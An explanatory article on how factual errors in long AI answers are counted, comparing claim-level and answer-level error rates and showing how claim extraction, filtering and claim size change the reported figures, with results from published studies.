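# Claim-Level and Answer-Level Error Rates in Long AI Answers: Extracting, Checking and Aggregating Claims

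## Two ways to count errors in a long answer

In long AI answers, the claim-level error rate is the share of statements that are factually wrong, and the answer-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such statement. Researchers and AI companies publish both, often under the name "hallucination rate" (a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis). For the same set of answers, one rate can be several times the other.

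A grader can mark a short answer, such as the name of Australia's capital, as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) grades short answers this way. A biography is harder to mark because it makes many statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people and had annotators split each biography into short statements. The average biography contained between 26 and 41 statements, depending on the system. Marking each sentence instead would not have helped much, because a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Under the strict rule that one unsupported statement makes the whole answer wrong, an answer with two thirds of its statements supported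 scores zero, the same as an answer with a tenth of them supported.

One could instead ask a person to read the whole answer and give it an overall mark. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested this on chatbot answers to medical questions. Annotators rated each answer on a three-point scale and then went through it section by section. Where they disagreed with each other or with an AI checker, medical experts and fact-checkers decided whether the section contained an error. The overall ratings correlated only weakly with the share of erroneous sections (−0.39). Among answers of three or more sections that got the best possible rating, most had at least one erroneous section, and several had errors in more than half of their sections. These counts are uncertain, because the experts and fact-checkers often disagreed and had seen comments arguing that an error was there, but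 a reader's overall impression is still a poor substitute for going through the statements.

### The two rates

A claim is one statement taken from an answer that can be true or false by itself; many papers call it an atomic fact. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides which claims are wrong. Suppose there are $N$ answers, and answer $i$ contains $n_i$ claims, of which $w_i$ are wrong. Then

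$$\text{claim-level rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{answer-level rate} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } w_i \geq 1}{N}$$

Take four answers:

| Answer | Claims | Wrong claims | Contains an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | no |
| B | 10 | 0 | no |
| C | 10 | 1 | yes |
| D | 25 | 4 | yes |
| Total | 50 | 5 | 2 of 4 |

The claim-level error rate is 5/50, or 10%, and the answer-level error rate is 2/4, or 50%. Both are correct for the same four answers, but neither can be calculated from the other.

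The answer-level rate has several names. In work on summaries, it is called the summary-level rate. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of test sets for programs that check summaries and other text, converts sentence labels into summary labels by counting a summary as consistent only if every sentence in it is. Company reports tend to use "response level". *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) uses "hallucination density" for claims and "hallucination frequency" for answers, perhaps the clearest pair of terms.

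The term "hallucination rate" is ambiguous by itself. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, it means the percentage of factual claims that contain an error. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, it means the proportion of cases in which the model's response had at least one hallucinated item. The four answers above would have a hallucination rate of 10% under OpenAI's definition and 50% under the clinical one.

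OpenAI also gives a response-level figure, but it counts only responses with at least one major factual error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the same card, shows errors in 12.7% of the older o3 model's claims and major errors in 22.0% of its responses. For the GPT-5 reasoning model, the figures are 4.5% and 4.8%. These two are close partly because minor errors count towards the claim-level rate but not the response-level rate. Including them in the response-level rate would either raise it or leave it unchanged.

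Real systems can also swap places depending on the rate. Das and colleagues tested eight legal question-answering systems, each of which looks up passages of law and has a language model write an answer from them. On 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a system that combined keyword search with GPT-4 had errors in 2.9% of its claims and 30.9% of its answers. Another, which combined a neural search model with the open model Mixtral-8x7B, had errors in 4.7% of its claims but only 21.5% of its answers. The GPT-4 system is better by the first measure and clearly worse by the second. It also wrote more than twice as much, 13.5 claims per answer against 6.0, which gave each answer more chances to go wrong. (The two claim-level figures appear to be averages taken answer by answer. Pooling all the claims, from the error counts that Das and colleagues publish, gives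 roughly 3.1% and 4.3%, and the order stays the same.)

### Who needs which rate

Someone about to act on one answer, such as a patient or a lawyer with a deadline, mostly wants the answer-level rate. They want to know whether the text contains any error, because finding out themselves means checking all of it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools that answer questions about a set of documents, found some hallucination in 12 of 40 answers. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, Google's document assistant. These figures are rough because the study had only 10 to 15 answers per tool.

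In the same study, ChatGPT and Gemini had equal answer-level rates, but flawed ChatGPT answers contained 1.5 hallucinations on average and flawed Gemini answers contained 4. The answer-level rate doesn't reflect this difference, which matters a good deal to an editor who has to repair the text. A reader who wants a single date from a long answer and will ignore the rest is closer to drawing one claim at random, so the claim-level rate is the better guide for that reader.

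A developer who wants to know whether a new version has improved usually needs the claim-level rate, because it falls even when the corrected answers still contain errors. Suppose the new version corrects three of the four wrong claims in answer D. The claim-level rate falls from 10% to 4%, but the answer-level rate stays at 50% because D still contains an error. This difference mattered a great deal for early systems. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported only 58.3% of the statements in ChatGPT's biographies, which averaged about 35 statements each. Nearly every biography must have contained at least one unsupported statement, so an answer-level rate would have been close to 100% and almost useless to developers. Now that the best systems get only a few percent of their claims wrong, improvements can also lower the answer-level rate noticeably, so it has become worth reporting.

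One weakness of the claim-level rate is that padding lowers it. If the four answers gained 50 true but pointless claims, the rate would halve to 5% even though every error remained. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with a published method that rewards every claim supported by evidence, relevant or not, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. When they excluded irrelevant claims from the count, the share of supported claims dropped by 4 to 15 percentage points for every long-answer method they compared. A developer who tracks only the claim-level rate may therefore be rewarding a system for writing longer answers.

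### What counts as wrong

Both rates depend on what counts as a wrong claim. The two common tests are factuality, which is whether the claim is true, and faithfulness, which is whether it is supported by a given source, such as the article that a system was told to summarise.

Suppose a system summarises a news report about the repainting of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and the summary mentions that the bridge opened in 1932. The claim is true, so it passes the factuality test, but the report gives no opening date, so it fails the faithfulness test. *SummaC* (2021), a paper on detecting errors in summaries, calls such a summary accurate but inconsistent. Conversely, if the report had misprinted the date as 1923 and the summary had copied it, the claim would be faithful but false.

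*SummaC* argues that the distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness made little practical difference in 2021, because the summarisers of that period were mostly wrong when they departed from the source. This argument is weaker for current models, which have a lot of knowledge and tend to add background. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of testing one of these properties when the evaluation was meant to test the other. They defined both tests as answer-level rules. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if some claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is untrue. The two rules give different results when an answer is right and adds a true detail that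 the reference lacks.

Human annotators then applied the factual-correctness rule to 900 answers from three small models, and Valjakka and colleagues compared their labels with those of AI judges. The annotators found a hallucination in 51% of the answers from one of these models, Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 flagged about 99% of that model's answers when its instructions described faithfulness, and about 59% when they separated "missing from the reference" from "contradicted by it". Another strong judge, Claude Opus 4.7, stayed within four points of the human figure under either set of instructions, so a judge's behavior depends on more than the wording. The false alarms came largely from added detail. In a separate test, removing the extra material from the answers reduced the share of correct answers that a judge wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. Faithfulness was an unusually harsh test here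 because the reference answers were very short. A full document would support many more of the added details.

The choice of test can change whether summaries by people or by language models score higher. Earlier studies found the models' summaries more consistent, typically by treating anything absent from the source as a hallucination. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four automatic methods to check each claim against outside knowledge, and the human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. A likely reason is that people add true background when they summarise, which a source-only check counts as hallucination.

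Whether to test for faithfulness or factuality depends on the task. A hospital that wants a patient's notes condensed needs faithfulness, because a plausible addition from general medical knowledge could be false for that patient. A student who asks an open question needs factuality. Some answers need both tests. For example, *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, sorts the claims in each summary into those that restate the abstract and those that add an explanation. It checks the restatements against the abstract and the explanations against the medical literature.

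Faithfulness and factuality checks are more alike in practice than they sound, because nobody can compare a claim with the world directly, so a factuality check also needs a text to consult. Min and colleagues explicitly define their score by whether a chosen knowledge source supports a statement, and they use Wikipedia for biographies. In a faithfulness check, the text limits what the answer may say, while in a factuality check it stands in for the world, despite any gaps or mistakes it has.

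### Where claim counting came from

The practice of splitting a text into small units of content is older than chatbots. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to score summaries. Several people summarise the same material, and annotators identify the short pieces of content in their summaries, called summary content units. Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries in which it appears. To score a new summary, annotators add up the weights of the units it contains and compare the total with the highest possible for that number of units. The score reflects whether a summary includes what people thought important, but it doesn't measure whether the content is true.

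In 2023, Min and colleagues also split text into small units, but they checked whether a knowledge source supported each one. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, lists its assumptions, including that every statement counts the same. The Pyramid's weights are therefore dropped, and a wrong middle name lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong cause of death. The score is the share of supported statements in each answer, averaged across answers, so it differs slightly from the pooled claim-level rate. It measures only precision, meaning how much of what the system wrote is supported, and a system can raise it by writing less or by declining to answer.

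Even so, the main later methods for scoring long answers, such as SAFE and VeriScore (both 2024), also count claims, and OpenAI cites FActScore as a precedent when it reports claim-level rates on public tests of long answers.

These methods share three basic steps, extraction, checking and aggregation, which *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) divides slightly more finely. Extraction splits an answer into claims and, ideally, leaves out statements nobody could check, such as a chatbot's remark that the pigment in beetroot is like a superhero cape. Checking compares each claim with evidence, such as a supplied document, an encyclopedia or a set of search results, and gives it a verdict such as supported or contradicted. Aggregation combines the verdicts into a score. The claim-level and answer-level rates differ only in aggregation, so an evaluator who has a verdict for every claim can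 report both without checking anything further.

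## Extracting the claims from an answer

The denominator of a claim-level error rate is the number of claims extracted, which depends on the extraction method as well as the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran four methods on the same 396 chatbot answers and got about 7,400 claims from one method and nearly 28,000 from another. The methods differ in how finely they divide sentences and in what they count as a claim. An extractor can drop an opinion, miss a date, list a fact twice or misread a sentence, and any of these can change the error rate before checking begins.

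### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a chatbot's answer about Marie Curie's life includes the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, discovered radium with her husband Pierre in 1899 and won two Nobel Prizes". The only mistake is the year of the discovery, which was 1898. The extractor, usually a language model with written instructions, has to turn this sentence into claims that a judge can check one at a time.

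Software first splits the answer into sentences. Chatbot answers are full of bulleted lists whose items have no full stop, and ordinary sentence-splitting software would treat a whole list as one sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore split at line breaks first. A list item can still be unclear by itself. "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice to businesses or a description of what one business did, and often only the line above the list shows which is meant.

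The next step is selection, in which the extractor keeps only what evidence could confirm or refute. Everything in the Curie sentence can be checked this way. If it had begun "The brilliant Marie Curie", a careful extractor would have removed "brilliant" and kept the rest. In a real example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence described a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and their extractor removed "mind blowing" but kept the number.

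The extractor also has to identify what each word refers to and which parts of the sentence belong together. "Her husband" is Marie Curie's husband, and "with her husband Pierre" describes the discovery, not the prizes. An extractor that attached the phrase to the prizes might write "Marie and Pierre Curie won two Nobel Prizes together", which is false because they shared the 1903 physics prize and she won the 1911 chemistry prize alone. A judge would then record an error that the chatbot did not make.

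Decomposition splits the sentence into separate claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Pierre was Marie Curie's husband.
4. Marie Curie discovered radium with Pierre.
5. Marie Curie discovered radium in 1899.
6. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.

Only claim 5 is wrong, so the error rate for this sentence is one in six, or 17%.

The list also shows decontextualisation, which means adding the context a claim needs to make sense alone. The original has one subject for several statements, so the extractor has to repeat the name with "born in 1867". Sometimes the missing context is in the user's question. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who plays Harley in the television series *Stuck in the Middle* and gets the answer "Jenna Ortega".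 The claim has to include the role and the series before it can be checked. Adding too much context can introduce an error into a correct claim. "Marie Curie, who discovered radium in 1899, won two Nobel Prizes" adds the wrong date to a correct statement, and a judge could mark both this claim and claim 5 as wrong.

Finally, the extractor removes duplicates. "Marie Curie discovered radium" adds nothing to claims 4 and 5, and keeping it would lower the error rate to one in seven. Repetition across sentences is harder to catch. If the answer ends by mentioning "the discovery of 1899" again, an extractor that reads one sentence at a time will list the date twice, so the same mistake is counted twice. This changes the claim-level rate but not the answer-level rate, because the answer contains an error either way. Metropolitansky and Larson removed 452 duplicates out of 73,681 claims, but only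 looked for repeats within the same sentence. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also examined repetition across the whole answer, and found that redundant claims were the most common extraction fault.

### Five ways of doing it

FActScore has the simplest procedure. It gives a language model one sentence at a time, without the sentences around it, and asks for a list of short facts. It has no selection step and doesn't replace pronouns, so a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game". This did little harm in the original study, because Min and colleagues checked every claim against the Wikipedia article about the person, which made it clear who the pronoun referred to. Human annotators also corrected the model's lists. They split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model split too finely more often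 than too coarsely. The automatic version of FActScore uses the lists without this correction.

SAFE checks claims with a web search, so a claim about "his film credits" is useless unless it names the person. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE uses FActScore's splitting instructions almost unchanged and adds two steps for every claim. A model first rewrites vague references, then decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. SAFE's developers justified the relevance check with an answer about the Eiffel Tower that also mentioned that the Nile is in Egypt.

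Song and colleagues never saw an answer go off topic like that in their own experiments. When they ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were in fact relevant. For example, when a person asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside and the answer named one in Sicily, SAFE discarded the claim about when it was built. Five texts are too few for a reliable rate, but the check does remove some claims that a judge should have seen. It also adds computation. By Wan and colleagues' count, an answer with 19 sentences and 57 claims needs 133 calls to a language model before any searching starts, because each claim goes through two extra steps.

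VeriScore extracts claims, replaces pronouns and filters out unverifiable content in one pass. It works through the answer sentence by sentence, giving the model each sentence along with up to three sentences before it, one sentence after it and the user's question, so that the model can tell what the pronouns refer to. The prompt limits extraction to verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or identity the reader needs. It excludes opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experiences.

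Song and colleagues showed three annotators 120 texts with the claim lists that SAFE and VeriScore had extracted from them, and asked which list covered the verifiable content better. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. They complained about SAFE claims such as "3.2 is a number", and about four separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a museum, one of the best of its kind, and one of the best in the world. The researchers left out SAFE's relevance check to save money, which was slightly unfair to SAFE because the check removes some worthless claims. In the five-text trial, though, such claims made up only about 5% of the total, so including the check would probably not have changed the result.

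Claimify is Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, and the most cautious of the five. It has separate stages for selection, disambiguation and decomposition. In the selection stage, a model reads each sentence along with the five before it and the five after it, then discards the sentence, trims it to its checkable part or passes it on unchanged. The model does this three times, and the sentence goes forward only if the model finds something checkable at least twice.

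The disambiguation stage has no counterpart in the other methods. Claimify looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "next year" in an undated answer, and for grammar that allows two readings. It resolves the ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the right reading. Otherwise, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. One dropped item was "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or designed the project, so Claimify extracted nothing. The date of the announcement is the same on both readings, but an error in it would go unchecked. Claimify dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences because of ambiguity, depending on the language model that ran it.

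In the sentences it keeps, Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". This lets a judge see which words came from the answer and which the extractor added.

FaStfact extracts claims from chunks of the answer, ranging from one sentence to the whole text, and uses VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim. The model that extracts the claims also gives each one a provisional verdict, so that the obvious ones can skip the search. An extractor given the whole answer can detect that the conclusion repeats the introduction, and can find claims that no single sentence contains, such as that a process has two steps when the answer describes each step in its own paragraph. Wan and colleagues tried different chunk lengths, and chunks of 28 sentences or more gave claim counts closest to those of human annotators.

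They also compared several methods on 400 answers. FaStfact's count was off by 3.4 claims per answer on average, VeriScore's by 7.3, SAFE's by 14.3, and that of an extractor taken from FActScore by 21.3. The comparison favors FaStfact because the annotators made the reference lists by correcting its output. An annotator who corrects a list of 15 claims is likely to end up with about 15, but might well have accepted more if they had started from SAFE's list. The gap between SAFE and VeriScore is more informative because neither supplied the starting point, though VeriScore and FaStfact share a definition.

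### What filters do to the denominator

Suppose an answer contains ten checkable claims, one of them wrong, and five pieces of opinion or advice. If the extractor leaves out the opinions and advice, the claim-level error rate is 1 in 10, or 10%. If it keeps them and the judge marks them as unsupported, because no web page can support "you should visit in spring", the rate is 6 in 15, or 40%. A more lenient judge who accepts them all would get 1 in 15, or about 7%, for the same answer.

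At the answer level, this answer counts as wrong in every case because of its one real mistake. But an answer with no real mistakes and one piece of advice also counts as wrong if the extractor keeps opinions and the judge marks them as unsupported. Conversely, a filter can make a wrong answer count as correct by removing its only wrong claim.

The data that Min and colleagues published show how large the effect can be in practice. Their annotators could label a statement supported, not supported or irrelevant. They called a statement irrelevant if it was off topic, or if it merely elaborated on an earlier statement that had no support. For example, one biography of the singer Ylona Garcia named a television show in which, as far as Wikipedia knows, she never appeared. The follow-up statement that it is a television show was then irrelevant. FActScore keeps irrelevant statements in the denominator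 and gives no credit for them, which amounts to treating them as errors. Leaving them out gives quite different error rates (the figures in the last column are approximate, because they come from average label shares):

| System | Irrelevant statements count as errors | Irrelevant statements left out |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 57.5% | about 51% |
| ChatGPT | 41.7% | about 35% |
| PerplexityAI | 28.5% | about 15% |

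The error rate halves for PerplexityAI, which searched the web and often copied what it found, including material about the wrong person. When asked for a biography of John Estes, it described the actor William Estes. Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because the statements about William Estes may all be true even though the reader wanted a biography of John Estes.

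Removing irrelevant claims lowers a system's score if those claims had been counted as supported, as they were in the study by Amatya and colleagues.

The same happens on a small scale with the Curie sentence. If the question had been "How was radium discovered?", a strict relevance filter might drop her birthplace, her year of birth and her prizes. Three claims would remain, one of them wrong, and the error rate would rise from 17% to 33%.

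Filters for speculation can reward hedging. The claim "The Curies discovered radium in 1899" is wrong. "The Curies may have discovered radium around 1899" leaves the reader with much the same false belief, but an extractor might drop it as speculation. Claimify, for instance, shortened a sentence about threatened organisms by removing the warning that they "may not survive much longer" without conservation. Removing a prediction is reasonable because nobody can check it yet, but the most important content of a medical answer may be in sentences with "may" and "could". A system that hedges all its doubtful statements could also get a low error rate because few of them reach the judge.

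Some evaluations filter claims later in the process. FaStfact lets the judge remove claims it labels unverifiable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) sorted claims into objective and subjective after extraction and scored only the objective ones. Two published error rates may therefore have different denominators even if the same extractor produced the claims.

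### Testing an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson test extraction for entailment, coverage and decontextualisation. Entailment means that each claim follows from the text. Coverage means that the claims include the checkable content and leave out the rest. Decontextualisation means that each claim contains enough context to get the right verdict.

The answers came from Microsoft Copilot and covered a wide range of topics. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim, and 63% did. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.72 after two rounds of discussion. People don't always agree on what is checkable, so an extractor can't agree with all of them.

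A language model broke each sentence into elements and labelled each one checkable or not, so that coverage could be measured more finely. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two checkable elements, the number of stars and the number of stripes, and one that isn't checkable, "iconic". An extractor that returns "the flag is iconic" and "the flag has numerous stars and stripes" misses both checkable elements, but a test that only looks at whole sentences would give it full marks because it returned claims for a sentence that contains facts.

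Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a 2024 method that splits and decontextualises sentences in one step. All four methods used GPT-4o.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements left out | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
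| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Most of these extractors rarely add anything that isn't in the answer, but they differ far more in what they keep. SAFE and DnD keep nearly everything, checkable or not, while VeriScore leaves out almost all the opinions but also loses 44% of the checkable elements. Claimify has the best balance, mostly because of its selection stage. Its combined coverage score was 83.7 out of 100, which fell to 54.4 without the selection stage and to 75.9 without the disambiguation stage.

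This test somewhat favored Claimify. One annotator was an author of the paper, and that annotator's labels settled most of the final disagreements. The annotators' guidelines also exclude the same kinds of sentence that Claimify drops. VeriScore defines a claim more narrowly, so it was never meant to extract some of the elements it "missed". Even so, the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than 30 percentage points. Wan and colleagues used an AI judge to look for claims that VeriScore had missed. These came to between 10% and 19% of the number extracted, depending on which model had written the answers, which is a much smaller loss but still a substantial one.

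If an extractor misses claims at random, the claim-level error rate stays about the same, because the extractor misses about the same share of wrong and correct claims. The answer-level rate falls, however, because an answer is counted as error-free if its only wrong claim is missed. With VeriScore's coverage in this test, that would happen to 44% of answers with a single wrong claim.

Unfaithful claims, meaning claims that don't follow from the answer, push the answer-level rate the other way. If 1% of claims are unfaithful and they fall at random, about a quarter of answers with 30 claims will contain at least one. At SAFE's 3.4%, about two thirds will. Some unfaithful claims happen to be true, so not all of them turn into false errors, but even an extractor that rarely produces unfaithful claims can noticeably raise the measured answer-level error rate. The exact percentages are uncertain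 because a language model decided which claims followed from the text, and it disagreed with the researchers on 5 of the 80 claims they checked by hand.

People find it hard to say whether a claim has "enough" context, so Metropolitansky and Larson looked at what happens when a judge checks it. For example, a guest named John Smith might speak in favour of government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might turn up Smith opposing regulation in healthcare. The judge would then call the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate.

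The test therefore compares each claim with a second version that includes as much context as possible. A language model searches for evidence on both and gives each a verdict. A claim fails if the two verdicts differ, or if both versions have support but the evidence for the original is about something else. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" fails in the second way if the search finds a building architect but the answer meant the architect of an immigration policy.

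About 80% of claims passed under each extraction method. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for 11% to 13% of claims. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since two searches on the same claim can return different pages. But it still suggests that missing context causes more wrong verdicts than misreading does, and that none of these methods has solved this problem.

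A more recent test gave much better results. Bouchard and colleagues extracted claims with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two of them checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim (0.2%) misrepresented the answer it came from, and 13 (about 3%) couldn't be understood without the surrounding text. The extractor also missed three claims. The one unfaithful claim affected one of the 15 answers, but with so few answers, the true share of affected answers could be a good deal higher or lower.

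The two studies also set different standards. Bouchard and colleagues asked whether a person could understand each claim alone, a test the John Smith claim would have passed. They didn't test whether extra context would have changed the verdict. The studies probably differ most in their texts. All 15 answers in the 2026 audit were biographies or responses to requests for facts about a chemical element, a scientific law, a nerve or a mountain.

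### Why biographies are easier

Biographies and lists of facts suit extraction unusually well. Nearly every sentence is about the same subject, so it is usually clear who "she" refers to. The statements tend to include specific names, places and dates, and most are true or false regardless of the sentence before. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly for these reasons. Biographies also contain few opinions, so an extractor without a filter does less harm. SAFE tends to keep uncheckable material, which would do little harm on a biography of Marie Curie but a lot on the Copilot answers, where more than a third of the sentences had no factual claim.

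Song and colleagues measured this variation by running VeriScore's extractor on GPT-4's responses to different kinds of prompt. Biographies averaged 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence, layperson's explanations 1.71, responses to a collection of everyday ChatGPT requests 0.92, and short stories 0.03. An extractor's treatment of uncheckable sentences therefore hardly affects the result for biographies, but it almost entirely determines the result for short stories.

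Claims are harder to extract from text about abstract subjects, even when the text is factual. Wan and colleagues reviewed the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a 19-sentence answer about the philosophical distinction between knowledge from reason and knowledge from experience, and judged 39 of them faulty. Several were vague, such as "The implications are significant", and many repeated each other because the answer returned to the same distinction in slightly different words. This is a single answer, and perhaps an extreme one, but a list of birthplaces and prizes would have given SAFE far less opportunity to produce repeated claims.

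Human corrections to FaStfact's claim lists suggest a smaller difference for this newer method. FaStfact had missed about 11% of the claims on the corrected lists for biographies and about 16% for essays, advice and other open-ended answers. Annotators also rewrote about 10% of the claims from specialist questions, compared with 6% for biographies. Choi and colleagues had crowd workers review claims extracted from answers to closed and open questions, and all three workers agreed in 98.9% of the closed cases and 97.9% of the open ones. Their agreement doesn't prove that the extraction was right, and they may have missed omissions. Still, current models seem to handle ordinary explanatory text fairly well and to have most of their remaining difficulty with argumentative or hedged text.

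An argument loses its meaning when an extractor splits it. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer about history which states that the impeachment of US President Andrew Johnson set the precedent that impeachment should be for serious misconduct and not for political disagreement. Splitting this gives "Johnson's impeachment set a precedent", which is nearly empty, and "impeachment should be for serious misconduct", which is an opinion that the answer only reported. With some effort, a judge could check the original claim against the work of historians, but could not check either piece this way.

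Reported views cause a similar problem. Claimify dropped a sentence that began "According to CNN" and went on to say that solar power could dominate the American grid within ten years. This was partly because the sentence didn't make clear whether CNN or the chatbot had made the prediction. If CNN made it, the judge needs to check what CNN reported, but nobody can yet check a prediction by the chatbot.

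Some gaps are hard to notice. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no pronouns or ambiguous grammar, so Claimify may well accept it, but its truth depends on a period that the sentence doesn't mention. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. Much ordinary writing omits dates, so rejecting every undated sentence would leave little to check.

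## How claim size changes the error rate

The Curie sentence contains one mistake, the year 1899. Split into six claims, it has an error rate of one in six, or 17%. An extractor could also split it into three claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867.
2. Marie Curie discovered radium with her husband Pierre in 1899.
3. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.

The error rate is now one in three, or 33%. If the judge checks the whole sentence as a single claim, it is 100%.

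The answer-level rate is the same in all three cases if the extractor loses nothing and the judge makes no mistakes, because the answer contains an error no matter how it is divided. The answer-level rate equals the claim-level rate when each whole answer counts as one claim.

Splitting the answer into smaller claims lowers the error rate here because it separates one wrong detail from the correct ones, but it can also raise the rate. Suppose the answer also falsely said that Curie won a bronze medal in fencing at the 1900 Olympics. If that counts as one claim, two of the seven claims are wrong, or 29%. If it is split into four claims (she competed at the Olympics, she fenced there, she won a medal, it was bronze), five of the ten are wrong, or 50%.

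Claims have no natural size that everyone would choose. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a collection of hand-labelled ChatGPT answers, people and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims than people for 48 of these and fewer for 18.

### The same biographies, split seven ways

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of extracting claims from the same biographies. They used 6,000 biographies from the FActScore study, 500 from each of 12 language models, and checked all the claims with the same automatic judge.

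Most of the setups gave a language model instructions and a few worked examples. One used a prompt from WiCE, a 2023 dataset of Wikipedia claims. The team's own setup produced the smallest claims and follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that the simplest facts state one property of one thing or one relation between two things. A third setup took claims from each sentence's grammar and used a language model only to make them readable. Each score below is the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, so a higher score means a lower error rate.

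| Extraction setup | Claims per biography | Average score | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 34.0% | 31.8% |
| Prompt with each sentence's grammar marked | 28.1 | 33.8% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 35.2% | 34.1% |
| FActScore examples, told to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 34.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| Claims taken from grammar | 33.2 | 24.1% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
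| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 32.4% | 31.1% |

The WiCE and Russell-style prompts gave the same average score, although the Russell-style prompt produced more than twice as many claims. Individual models' scores changed in both directions: with the smaller Russell-style claims, GPT-4's score fell from 54.8% to 51.1%, while the score for Alpaca 13B, an early open model, rose from 35.1% to 38.9%. Part of Alpaca's rise may come from FActScore's penalty for biographies with few claims, because the WiCE prompt produced only about 11 claims per Alpaca biography.

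The worked examples affected the size of the claims more than the instructions did. Telling the model to split as much as possible had almost no effect when the examples stayed the same.

The grammar-based setup scored about ten points below the rest, largely because its claims were poor. Only 86% followed from their source sentences. For example, it turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia article is unlikely to support.

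The choice of setup also changed which model scored higher. Vicuna 7B beat the larger Vicuna 13B in five setups and lost in two, and cutting the fixed examples in the FActScore prompt from seven to one reversed their order. Unfaithful claims seem to be the cause, not claim size. When Wanner and colleagues removed every claim that didn't follow from its sentence, the larger model scored higher in all seven setups. The data included refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", and an extractor can easily turn a refusal into claims that were never in the text.

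Extraction faults affect scores much less when they are rare and minor. *VetScore* (2026), which introduces a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 passages and found that 11 had been split incorrectly. Correcting these faults changed the scores of those 11 passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

### When splitting helps the judge

The biographies had no human verdicts for these new claims, so the experiment couldn't show which setup was most accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, used texts that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. A judge checked each text whole and then as separate claims, and the researchers combined the claim scores into one verdict. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives about 50%.

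| Texts | Judge | Not split | VeriScore claims | FActScore claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

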